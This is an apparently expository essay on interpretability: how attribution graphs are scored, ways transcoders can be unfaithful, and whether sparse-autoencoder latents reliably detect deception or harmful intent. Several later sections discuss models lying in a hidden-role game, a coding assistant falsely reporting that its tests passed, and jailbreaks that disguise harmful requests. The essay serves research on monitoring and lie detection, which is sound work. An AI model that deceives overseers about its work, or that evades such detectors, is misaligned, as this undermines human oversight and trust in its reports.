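With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from its sources. A source s with value aₛ contributes aₛ × w to target t, where w measures how well the direction that s writes matches the pattern that t reads. For example, if aₛ is 2 and w is 0.5, the contribution is 1. This contribution is the weight of the arrow from s to t, and the weights of all the arrows into a latent add up to its value before the threshold.

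A source can also affect the output through other latents. To measure this, researchers take the absolute value of every arrow and divide by the total going into each node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The resulting matrix A has an entry for each target and source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and adding up all paths gives the influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

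Here I is the identity matrix, A² contains two-step paths, A³ contains three-step paths, and so on. The sum ends because arrows only run forward through the model. The shorter formula follows from (I − A)(I + A + A² + …) = I, and lets a computer add up the contributions of all the paths with one matrix inversion.

Take a graph in which the output gets 0.7 of its input from a latent and 0.3 from an error node. The latent gets 0.8 of its input from a token in the prompt and 0.2 from another error node. The influences on the output are:

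| Source | Influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Latent | 0.7 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.3 |
| Token | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Error node feeding the latent | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

Researchers summarise such a graph with two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines concisely. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through latents, which in this example is 0.56. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's inputs that do not come from errors, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1 and the latent has a weight of 0.7, so completeness is

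(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.26 / 1.7 = 0.74

This calculation counts only the two nodes that have inputs. If we also counted the token and error nodes, and treated them as fully explained because no error feeds into them, the graph would score 0.84. A path interrupted by an error counts partly toward completeness but not at all toward the replacement score.

Because both scores use absolute values, they can understate the importance of an error. Suppose a latent receives +6 and −5 from two other latents and +1 from an error node. The error is 1/12 of the total by absolute value, so the inputs look about 92% explained. But the net input is 2, and the error supplies half of it. If the activation threshold is 1.5, the latent would be inactive without the error.

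### What the scores reward

Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for a CLT graph of a single prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". A graph of the same prompt made with per-layer transcoders, whose latents each write to just one layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. Across their evaluation set of 260 prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than anything else they tried, and adding more latents helped less and less.

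CLT graphs and per-layer graphs have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, and path length probably explains most of the difference. If errors supply 20% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. A CLT graph can therefore have a better replacement score just because its paths are shorter, which is an improvement only if the original model also takes fewer steps.

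The scores also don't follow reconstruction closely. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares graphs from several types of SAE on 300 conversations. A "nested" SAE had the highest completeness and replacement scores, although its reconstruction error was slightly higher than an ordinary SAE's (0.167 against 0.162). Both scores rose as conversations got longer, for unclear reasons, so a long conversation with a score of 0.7 isn't necessarily better explained than a short one with 0.6.

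### From the full graph to the published diagram

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. When pruning it, Ameisen and colleagues by default keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. Anything they discard counts as error when they recompute the scores. For a prompt about an invented acronym, the effect was:

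| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can't easily follow 55 nodes either, so researchers group similar latents by hand into "supernodes", leave out parts they find uninteresting, and draw a diagram with perhaps ten boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because omitting necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents for "this is a maths problem", would lower the score. The diagram most readers see therefore has no measure of how much it leaves out. It also contains any labelling mistakes the researchers made, like the addition latent they first took for "the sum ends in 5".

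*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) scores the simplified graph by grouping latents automatically and counting only influence that flows through the groups. It calls these scores replacement and completeness too, so readers need to check whether a published score refers to the full graph or the simplified one.

### How well graphs predict the effect of changes

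Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence in the graph predicts what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. A latent's total influence in the graph predicted this effect better than its direct arrow to the output did, and much better than its value alone. They also measured how removing one latent changed the values of later ones. The size of the change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with graph influence, where 1 would mean that both rank all pairs of latents in the same order.

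That is good evidence that the graph usually picks out the right latents. But the test does not distinguish positive from negative effects, and some of the agreement comes from the experiment's design. Suppose the graph has arrows from latent A to latent B and from B to C. The weight from A to B is a fixed calculation, so when researchers hold attention constant and turn A down, B is almost certain to fall. Only the change in C tests whether the graph describes the model correctly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this.

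A broader test compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers made the same change in both, such as altering one latent, and recorded how activations at later layers changed. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over subsequent layers, as the direction of the replacement's change gradually drifted from the original's and its size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size, because the original model rescales its activations after a change, while the local replacement keeps dividing by the values from before the change.

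Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error and higher graph scores, but they were slightly less accurate about the direction of a change and made larger errors about its size. A developer who chose a CLT by its reconstruction error could therefore end up with a less faithful one.

Many individual case studies work despite these results. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced a well-known one in the small model Gemma-2-2B with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method. The model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph has a group of latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set latents for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. Austin's probability fell from 44% to 9%, and Sacramento became the top answer at 30%.

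This is strong evidence that these latents affect which capital the model names. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the graph, because a multiplier of −4 or 10 takes the model far outside its usual range and the experiment counts as a success if the answer moves in the expected direction. Hanna and colleagues also had to choose which layers to change. Ameisen and colleagues, in their case studies, typically alter several latents together, try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as "very coarse" and say that, ideally, a graph would let them predict how changing any latent at any layer would affect any other.

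One addition experiment shows that an attribution graph can correctly separate a model's paths without being enough to predict its answer after an intervention. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, its graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

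### What to put in place of a removed component

These results also depend on how researchers remove part of a model. They can set its value to zero, replace it with its average, or copy in its value from another prompt (resampling). *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a case where the choice reverses the result. Suppose part of a model always outputs 5 on the task, and a later part answers "yes" if x + 5 is greater than 4. On half the prompts x is 1, so the answer is yes, and on the other half x is −3, so the answer is no. A researcher proposes a circuit (a set of components meant to explain the behaviour) that leaves out the constant part.

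If the researcher replaces the constant with zero, the circuit answers "no" every time and gets half the prompts wrong. If she replaces it with its value from another prompt, it is still 5, and the circuit gets every prompt right. The model needs the constant to work, but the constant carries no information about which answer is correct, so both results are accurate. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher says whether she wanted to know what the model needs or what carries information about the answer. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found such scores highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how components are replaced.

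The word "completeness" causes similar trouble. In earlier research on circuits, a circuit C was complete if removing any set of its components K did the same to the circuit's performance as to the whole model's:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is close to 0 for every K

where M is the model and F measures performance on the task. This is much closer to mechanistic faithfulness than the completeness score of an attribution graph, which involves no removals at all.

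### Steps that the graph leaves out

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the same team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The estimate is the researchers' impression, not a measured rate, but it means that the published case studies were selected from the successes. Ameisen and colleagues explain some of the failures in detail.

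In one example, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because of a latent that is active on tokens following "(b)". That is true but doesn't help explain how the model knew that B was correct. The model seems to do this by attending to the right option, but the graph treats attention as fixed. The researchers searched manually and found three latents that are active on correct answers. Interventions confirmed that these latents play a crucial role, but the researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

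Another failure involves a malware request whose letters were scrambled and capitalised at random to get past the model's safeguards. Haiku refused, and latents related to refusal were active when it began its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Readers can at least see from the error nodes that this graph is incomplete, whereas the multiple-choice graph looks like a finished explanation.

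A graph can also omit a cause because it shows only active latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active unless the model recognises the name in a question. If Haiku answers confidently about a person without having learned anything about them, it matters that these latents were off, but the graph leaves them out by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works well if a researcher already suspects which comparison will matter.

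### Adding attention to the graph

Later work has mostly tried to fix the problem with attention. How strongly one token attends to another depends on a score that an attention head (one of several units that do this in each layer) computes from the activations at both. If each activation is a sum of latents, the score is too:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the values of latents at the two tokens, and mᵢⱼ depends only on the head's weights and the latents' directions. Consider the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model continues with "Sally". An ordinary graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The largest term in the sum might pair a latent for "this token is Aunt" with one for "the previous token was Aunt", which would explain why the model looked there.

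With about 100 active latents at each token, the sum has 10,000 terms for every head and pair of tokens, so it has to be greatly simplified. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in this way and adds the results to attribution graphs. The research group OpenMOSS replaces both attention and the MLPs with sparse components, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools, offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

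Researchers can also simplify a model's attention by retraining it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes retraining GPT-2 so that few tokens attend to one another. Across ten pruned graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer attention heads to account for 90% of the attribution. The graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained GPT-2. Unless a developer deploys that version, it is another replacement whose faithfulness to the original needs testing.

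Including attention makes a graph more complete but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the steps in the graph. Two toy models show how a transcoder can reproduce every output correctly through steps that the original model doesn't use.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a model whose mechanism is fully known. It takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two units for every number:

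|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these same units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a latent that was active specifically on p and output the whole of p at once. The latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on p. The original model has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model hadn't.

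The sparsity penalty favours memorising p because that takes one active latent, while computing the output the way the model does takes three. Olah found that the appearance of memorising latents depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty, so they are likely to appear when there is enough of both.

Suppose the new latent's value is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and it adds that value to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), its value is 1 and the transcoder outputs (1, 1, 1), which matches the model. If a researcher lowers the first input to 0.9, the model outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent's value falls to 0.9 and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Each of these outputs depends on all three inputs in the transcoder but on only one in the model. Because the reconstruction error on p is zero, a researcher could not detect this difference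 from it.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In this example, the model's table for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's is all ones. Six of the nine entries are wrong by 1, which adds 6 to the squared difference that training would try to reduce. In Olah's experiment, training with this penalty removed the memorised latent but left some others slightly distorted. Latents that have large weights but are barely active can partly undermine the penalty. Matching the table perfectly may also be undesirable in a real model, where superposition adds small effects that aren't worth explaining.

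Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and there is a good argument that real transcoders have less freedom than it suggests. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably running the same one. Likewise, a transcoder has to reproduce the model's activations at every layer, so its computation can differ from the model's only within a single step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because a latent at an early layer can supply the output of a much later layer without using anything computed in between.

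### Several steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows the effect of this freedom in a small model that computes a logical function by a known mechanism. A CLT can replace the model's circuit of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output, and common sparsity penalties encourage this replacement.

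A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. Its first layer works out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. Its second layer outputs 1 if both pairs differ:

- The first layer has two units for each pair. Those for a and b are ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), and those for c and d have the same form. A unit is 1 if its pair differs in the right direction and 0 otherwise.
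- The second layer adds up the four units and computes ReLU(sum − 1), which is 1 only if two of them are active.

A faithful CLT would have one latent for each of these five units. But a CLT could instead act as a lookup table, with a first-layer latent for each combination of inputs. For example, the latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active only on (1, −1, 1, −1) and can write the correct outputs of both layers by itself. Twelve such latents, one for each combination in which at least one pair differs, reproduce the whole model without error.

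Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty for each active latent is its value times the length of its decoder vector, which joins together everything the latent writes to every layer. When both pairs differ, the faithful CLT uses three latents that each write a single 1, for a total penalty of 3. The lookup table uses one latent that writes three 1s, so its penalty is the length of (1, 1, 1), which is √3, or about 1.73. (The actual penalty also passes each latent's term through a function that levels off, which increases the single latent's advantage.) When only one pair differs, both have a penalty of 1. The lookup table therefore has the lower penalty overall, and training would lead to it.

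The resulting graph has arrows from the inputs to the lookup latent and from there straight to the answer. It has no error nodes, so its replacement and completeness scores are both 1, yet it omits the second step of the real computation. The usual steering test would not reveal this, because turning off the lookup latent removes everything it writes, and the answer disappears as expected from the graph. To find the missing step, a researcher would have to intervene in the original model between its two layers. Blocking the first layer's result for a and b changes the final output from 1 to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, although the graph has no path from that result to the answer.

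One possible fix is to penalize what a latent writes to each layer separately. In this example, the lookup latent's penalty would be √2 + 1, or about 2.41, when both pairs differ. That is closer to the faithful version's penalty of 3 but still lower, so this change alone would not steer training toward the faithful version.

It is uncertain whether this happens often in language models. A lookup table can cover 16 possible inputs but not every possible sentence, so shortcuts are probably found mainly for common or repeated patterns. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports preliminary evidence from real models, where CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. At least one explanation must then be wrong or incomplete, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the per-layer transcoder might be adding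 steps that don't exist.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a case where the CLT graph may misrepresent the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen, while the CLT graph reduces them to latents at the first layer. This simplification is mostly welcome, but it leaves out an interaction in the per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen latents also activate a latent for Denmark and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. If the original model does the same, the CLT graph is unfaithful.

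Switching to per-layer transcoders isn't an obvious solution. Ameisen and colleagues compared how per-layer and cross-layer transcoders respond to changes, and found that both matched the direction of the model's response about equally well. Per-layer transcoders matched its size more accurately one layer later, but the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders then grew slightly faster. Olah's memorising transcoder also covered only one layer, so per-layer transcoders can memorise too.

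For now, a direct arrow from the prompt to the answer is poor evidence that a model skipped the steps in between. A developer who sees one can't rule out, for example, that the model considered whether it was being tested before it answered. An intermediate latent that does appear in the graph is easier to check, because researchers can look for it with a second type of transcoder and then block the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether the answer changes.

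## Whether a feature detects a safety-relevant property

A latent can pass every test described so far and still be useless for detecting deception. It may recur across training runs, have an accurate label and affect the model's output, yet be active just as often when the model is honest as when it lies. To rule this out, a developer has to compare the latent's activation on known lies with its activation on known honest answers.

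### A diagnostic study of one latent

Suppose a developer wants to use a latent labelled "deception" to catch a coding assistant that falsely claims its code has passed every test. A proper study would have five parts:

1. The developer fixes the test in advance: which latent to use, how to combine its values across an answer's tokens (usually by taking the highest), and the threshold above which an answer counts as positive.
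2. The developer finds out which answers are lies without using the latent or its label. Here, the logs show whether the tests passed, and the transcript shows whether the assistant had seen the result.
3. The cases include honest answers that resemble lies, such as a truthful summary of a fraud trial, and lies that contain nothing suspicious, such as "All 48 tests passed".
4. The developer repeats the test on kinds of data that played no part in choosing the latent, and on other models if the claim is about models in general.
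5. A linear probe, and a reader who sees only the text, judge the same cases.

Researchers can search a dictionary for a latent that detects deception, as long as they test it on separate data. Dictionaries are so large that some latents will fit the search data by chance. If 10,000 latents had nothing to do with deception and each was active on a random half of all answers, about 11 of them would correctly classify at least 30 answers out of a set of 20 lies and 20 honest answers. A researcher who tried all 10,000 and reported the best would seem to have a good detector, but it would do no better than guessing on the next 40 answers.

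The negatives should also include honest mistakes. If the assistant misread the log and reported a pass, its answer is false but isn't a lie. Without such cases, a latent that tracks false statements in general would look like a lie detector.

Each model has its own dictionary, so a developer who wants to make a claim about models in general has to test whether the same procedure for choosing a latent works on other models.

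The last part, comparison with other methods, should be required for any claim that an SAE is useful. A linear probe uses the same activations and takes much less compute to train. If someone who reads only the answers catches as many lies as the latent does, the developer may not need the activations, unless the latent detects lies that the reader misses.

### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose the study finds a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. How far the developer can trust an alarm then depends on how often the model lies. For a million answers, the results would be:

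| Share of answers that are lies | Lies detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Researchers often test detectors on datasets in which half the examples are positive, so a latent that looks excellent in a paper could be wrong about more than 99% of the answers it flags in use. In the last row, a developer who reviewed the 10,089 flagged answers would still find 90 of the 100 lies without reading the other 990,000 answers. The latent would be good enough to select answers for review, but not to block them automatically or to conclude that the model is deceptive.

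Even a study with no false alarms does not by itself show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 honest answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so such a result is still compatible with a rate of about 1%. More generally, seeing no events in n independent trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. If 1 answer in 10,000 is a lie, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.009% for half of all alarms to be correct. To establish that rate, a developer would need around 33,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

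Small samples of lies cause the same problem. A latent that detects all 10 lies in a sample could have a true sensitivity as low as 74%. These figures assume independent cases, and 300 rewordings of one prompt provide much less evidence than 300 different prompts.

Longer answers are more likely to raise a false alarm when the developer scores each answer by the latent's highest activation. If the latent is wrongly active at 1 token in 10,000, about 5% of 500-token answers will raise a false alarm.

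Most research on SAE detectors reports the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is useful for comparing methods, but it makes detectors seem better than they would be in use. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 catches only about 45% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

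### Latents chosen by their labels

When a detector fails, the fault may be in the dictionary, the choice of latent, the label or the reference standard. Different evidence points to each:

| Source of the failure | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | A probe on the original activations works, but a probe on the SAE's reconstruction works less well |
| Choice of latent | Another latent in the same dictionary is a much better detector |
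| Label | The latent is often inactive on cases that fit its label, or active on cases that don't |
| Reference standard | When someone checks the apparent errors, the recorded truth turns out to be wrong |

The easiest way to choose a latent is to search for a suitable label. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. At two layers of each model, they sampled 500 labels from Neuronpedia's list and had a language model write passages that expressed each labelled concept. Some negative examples used a related word in another sense. For example, if the concept is riverbanks, a passage about savings might use the word "bank". Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

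They also tested steering. A language model judged whether a steered answer contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent, and Wu and colleagues combined these into a score from 0 to 2. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Language model given an instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
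| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent that originally had the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and uses the result as a direction. It is one of the simplest supervised methods, and it outperformed the latents on both tasks.

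The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a different latent from the same dictionary. Most of the failure therefore lies in the labels and the choice of latent. The labels came from these very latents, so an AUROC of 0.695 means that many passages fitting a label failed to activate the latent it described. Wu and colleagues put part of the blame on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. (For the smaller model, they used SAEs trained on a version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. That is unlikely to be the main problem, since the labelled latents did even worse on the larger model.)

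The ranking of the methods hardly changed when positives were made rarer, at about 1% of the test set. But the high scores support only limited conclusions, because the word counter's success shows that much of the task can be done from vocabulary alone, and because the concepts are properties of the passage, not of the model.

The best defence of SAEs on this benchmark concerns steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents in Gemma-2-9B using posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had already tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which it was most often active. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, steering with these latents did about as well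 as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Steering was still worse than telling the model to mention the topic.

This is good evidence that poor labels had limited the latents' performance. It is weaker evidence about a typical latent, because Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best 50 pairs from a dictionary of 131,000, while Wu and colleagues sampled theirs at random. The new topics may also have been easier, since prompting improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the score for including the right concept rose until it nearly matched prompting, which easier labels alone don't explain. But they tested steering by topic, and Wu and colleagues had found that latents better at detection were slightly worse at steering, so success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

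### Latents labelled as deception during lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of labelled latents for deception, but one of the least rigorous. The researchers wrote a transcript of a party game with hidden roles, in which the model secretly leads one faction. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

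DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined SAE latents for Gemma during some of these lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most cases. Of the latents they expected to be active, only "secrecy in interactions" reliably was. They also raised and lowered deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a latent for bananas with the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering itself seems to have worked.

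One strength of the reference standard is that the prompt assigns the model's role, so anyone can check whether its answer is false. But the prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. Bluffing in a game where everyone expects it is different from deceiving a user, and a latent that tracked only deception of users would correctly be inactive here.

DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many lies each latent missed, or its values when the model answered honestly in the same game, so the results don't give a sensitivity or a specificity. The "secrecy" latent may have been active just because the game is about secrets. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and call their findings preliminary. The results do show that a latent with "deception" in its label can be inactive during a plain lie.

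The labels may have been wrong, these may have been the wrong latents, or the dictionary may have lacked a suitable one. A linear probe trained on lies and honest answers from the same game would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe succeeded and no latent did, the dictionary would be missing a suitable latent. If some latent with an unrelated label did as well as the probe, the labels would be wrong.

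### Latents chosen with labelled examples

Choosing latents with labelled examples avoids the problem of mislabelled latents, but anyone who has such examples can also train a linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. They also trained five kinds of classifier directly on the model's activations.

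To avoid favouring either side, one study tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the available methods would help a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new test data. With plenty of training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would be slightly lower than without SAE classifiers.

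Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help most when good data are scarce, since a classifier with a few meaningful inputs has fewer ways to go wrong. They repeated the comparison with as few as 2 training examples and with positives as rare as 5%, and the SAE classifiers gave no meaningful improvement. When they deliberately flipped some of the training labels, an SAE classifier did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression.

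SAEs beat ordinary classifiers on 2.2% of tasks when the researchers used each latent's value at the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest value anywhere in the text. But the ordinary classifiers were still reading only the last token. When the researchers let them use the whole text too, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. The researchers had wanted the SAEs to win, but *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

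A weak baseline may also explain why SAE classifiers slightly outperformed probes in earlier work from Anthropic, on one dataset about the misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check, because they had no access to that dataset. They also mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE classifiers did better on safety-related datasets, though only against probes that read a single token.

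In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked on a task closer to what a safety team does. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers trained on harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, then tested on other collections with different jailbreaks. They made hard negatives by changing the task in apparently harmful requests to something innocent, such as listing synonyms for the key words.

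The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and more than 0.999 on the 3,850 unfamiliar examples. Even the best single latent didn't fit the training data well. Between 5 and 20 latents together (the researchers' summary and detailed results differ on the number) did almost perfectly on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the reverse, expecting a few meaningful latents to generalise better than a probe that could fit any accidental pattern in thousands of numbers.

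They also found that the SAE's dictionary was part of the problem. They trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine information from every latent. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap for classifiers based on a few latents, but only narrowed the reconstruction probe's gap from 0.048 to 0.039.

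Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations, and guess that more than one applies. The model might have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. The SAE might also represent accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones, so keeping only a few latents would not protect against them. These results contributed to the team's decision to deprioritise SAE research.

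Even the linear probe's score would need checking before use on real traffic. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 and a threshold set for 1 false alarm per 10,000 harmless requests would catch about 74% of harmful requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, about 43% of its alarms would be correct. That would be very good for such a rare event, but 3,850 examples are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate that low.

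Harmful intent is also a property of the user, not of the model. Detecting it is useful for safety, but a request usually contains most of the evidence for it, while a model's lie, such as "All 48 tests passed", may look exactly like an honest answer. Smith and colleagues cite a more relevant comparison by Apollo Research, in which linear probes also outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour by models.

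### Latents that respond to surface words

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. The latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but it detected only the English expression. A label scorer that used only English passages would not have found this mistake. Similarly, a deception latent that a developer validated in English might miss every lie the model told in French.

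Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, systematically checked whether "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or only to words that are common in it. Earlier researchers had found these features by looking for latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But words such as "wait" and "therefore" are also much more common in models' reasoning, so this method could easily select latents for those words.

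Researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they found the words that activated it most, then inserted a few of these words into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No latent passed all the tests.

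The first problem is the choice of latent, since the two kinds of text differed in vocabulary as well as in reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that SAE training can make this worse by keeping a constant cue and discarding whatever varies around it. Suppose an activation has a cue of strength 1 in one direction and a varied part of total strength 1 spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.4, the best code reduces each strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue falls to 0.8. About 95% of the varied components become zero and the rest shrink, so only about 1% of the varied part's squared length remains.

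The calculation shows how a penalty can favour the word "wait" over the reasoning around it, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. In this simple model, the varied part averages to zero, so a linear probe couldn't use it to recognise reasoning either. Ma and colleagues offer the calculation only as motivation for their tests.

Ma and colleagues also set a strict standard for a reasoning feature. They counted a latent as driven by words if inserting the words raised its value well above its level on ordinary text, even if the value stayed far below its level on real reasoning. They used the insertion method that had the largest effect. Some of these latents may respond partly to words and partly to something deeper, and Ma and colleagues accept that the two often go together. The distinction matters less for a detector, because a latent that activates whenever someone writes "wait"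 is a bad detector whatever else it represents.

A developer could easily adapt the test to deception. One of the lies in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game begins "Let me be unequivocally clear", so a latent chosen using such lies might respond to emphatic reassurance rather than deception. The developer could test for this by inserting the phrase into honest answers or rewriting the lies less emphatically.

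### Errors in the reference standard

Sometimes a misleading result comes from the test data rather than the latent. In an early version of the DeepMind study, one of the best latents for separating harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a latent for punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI-written passages ended in a full stop more often.

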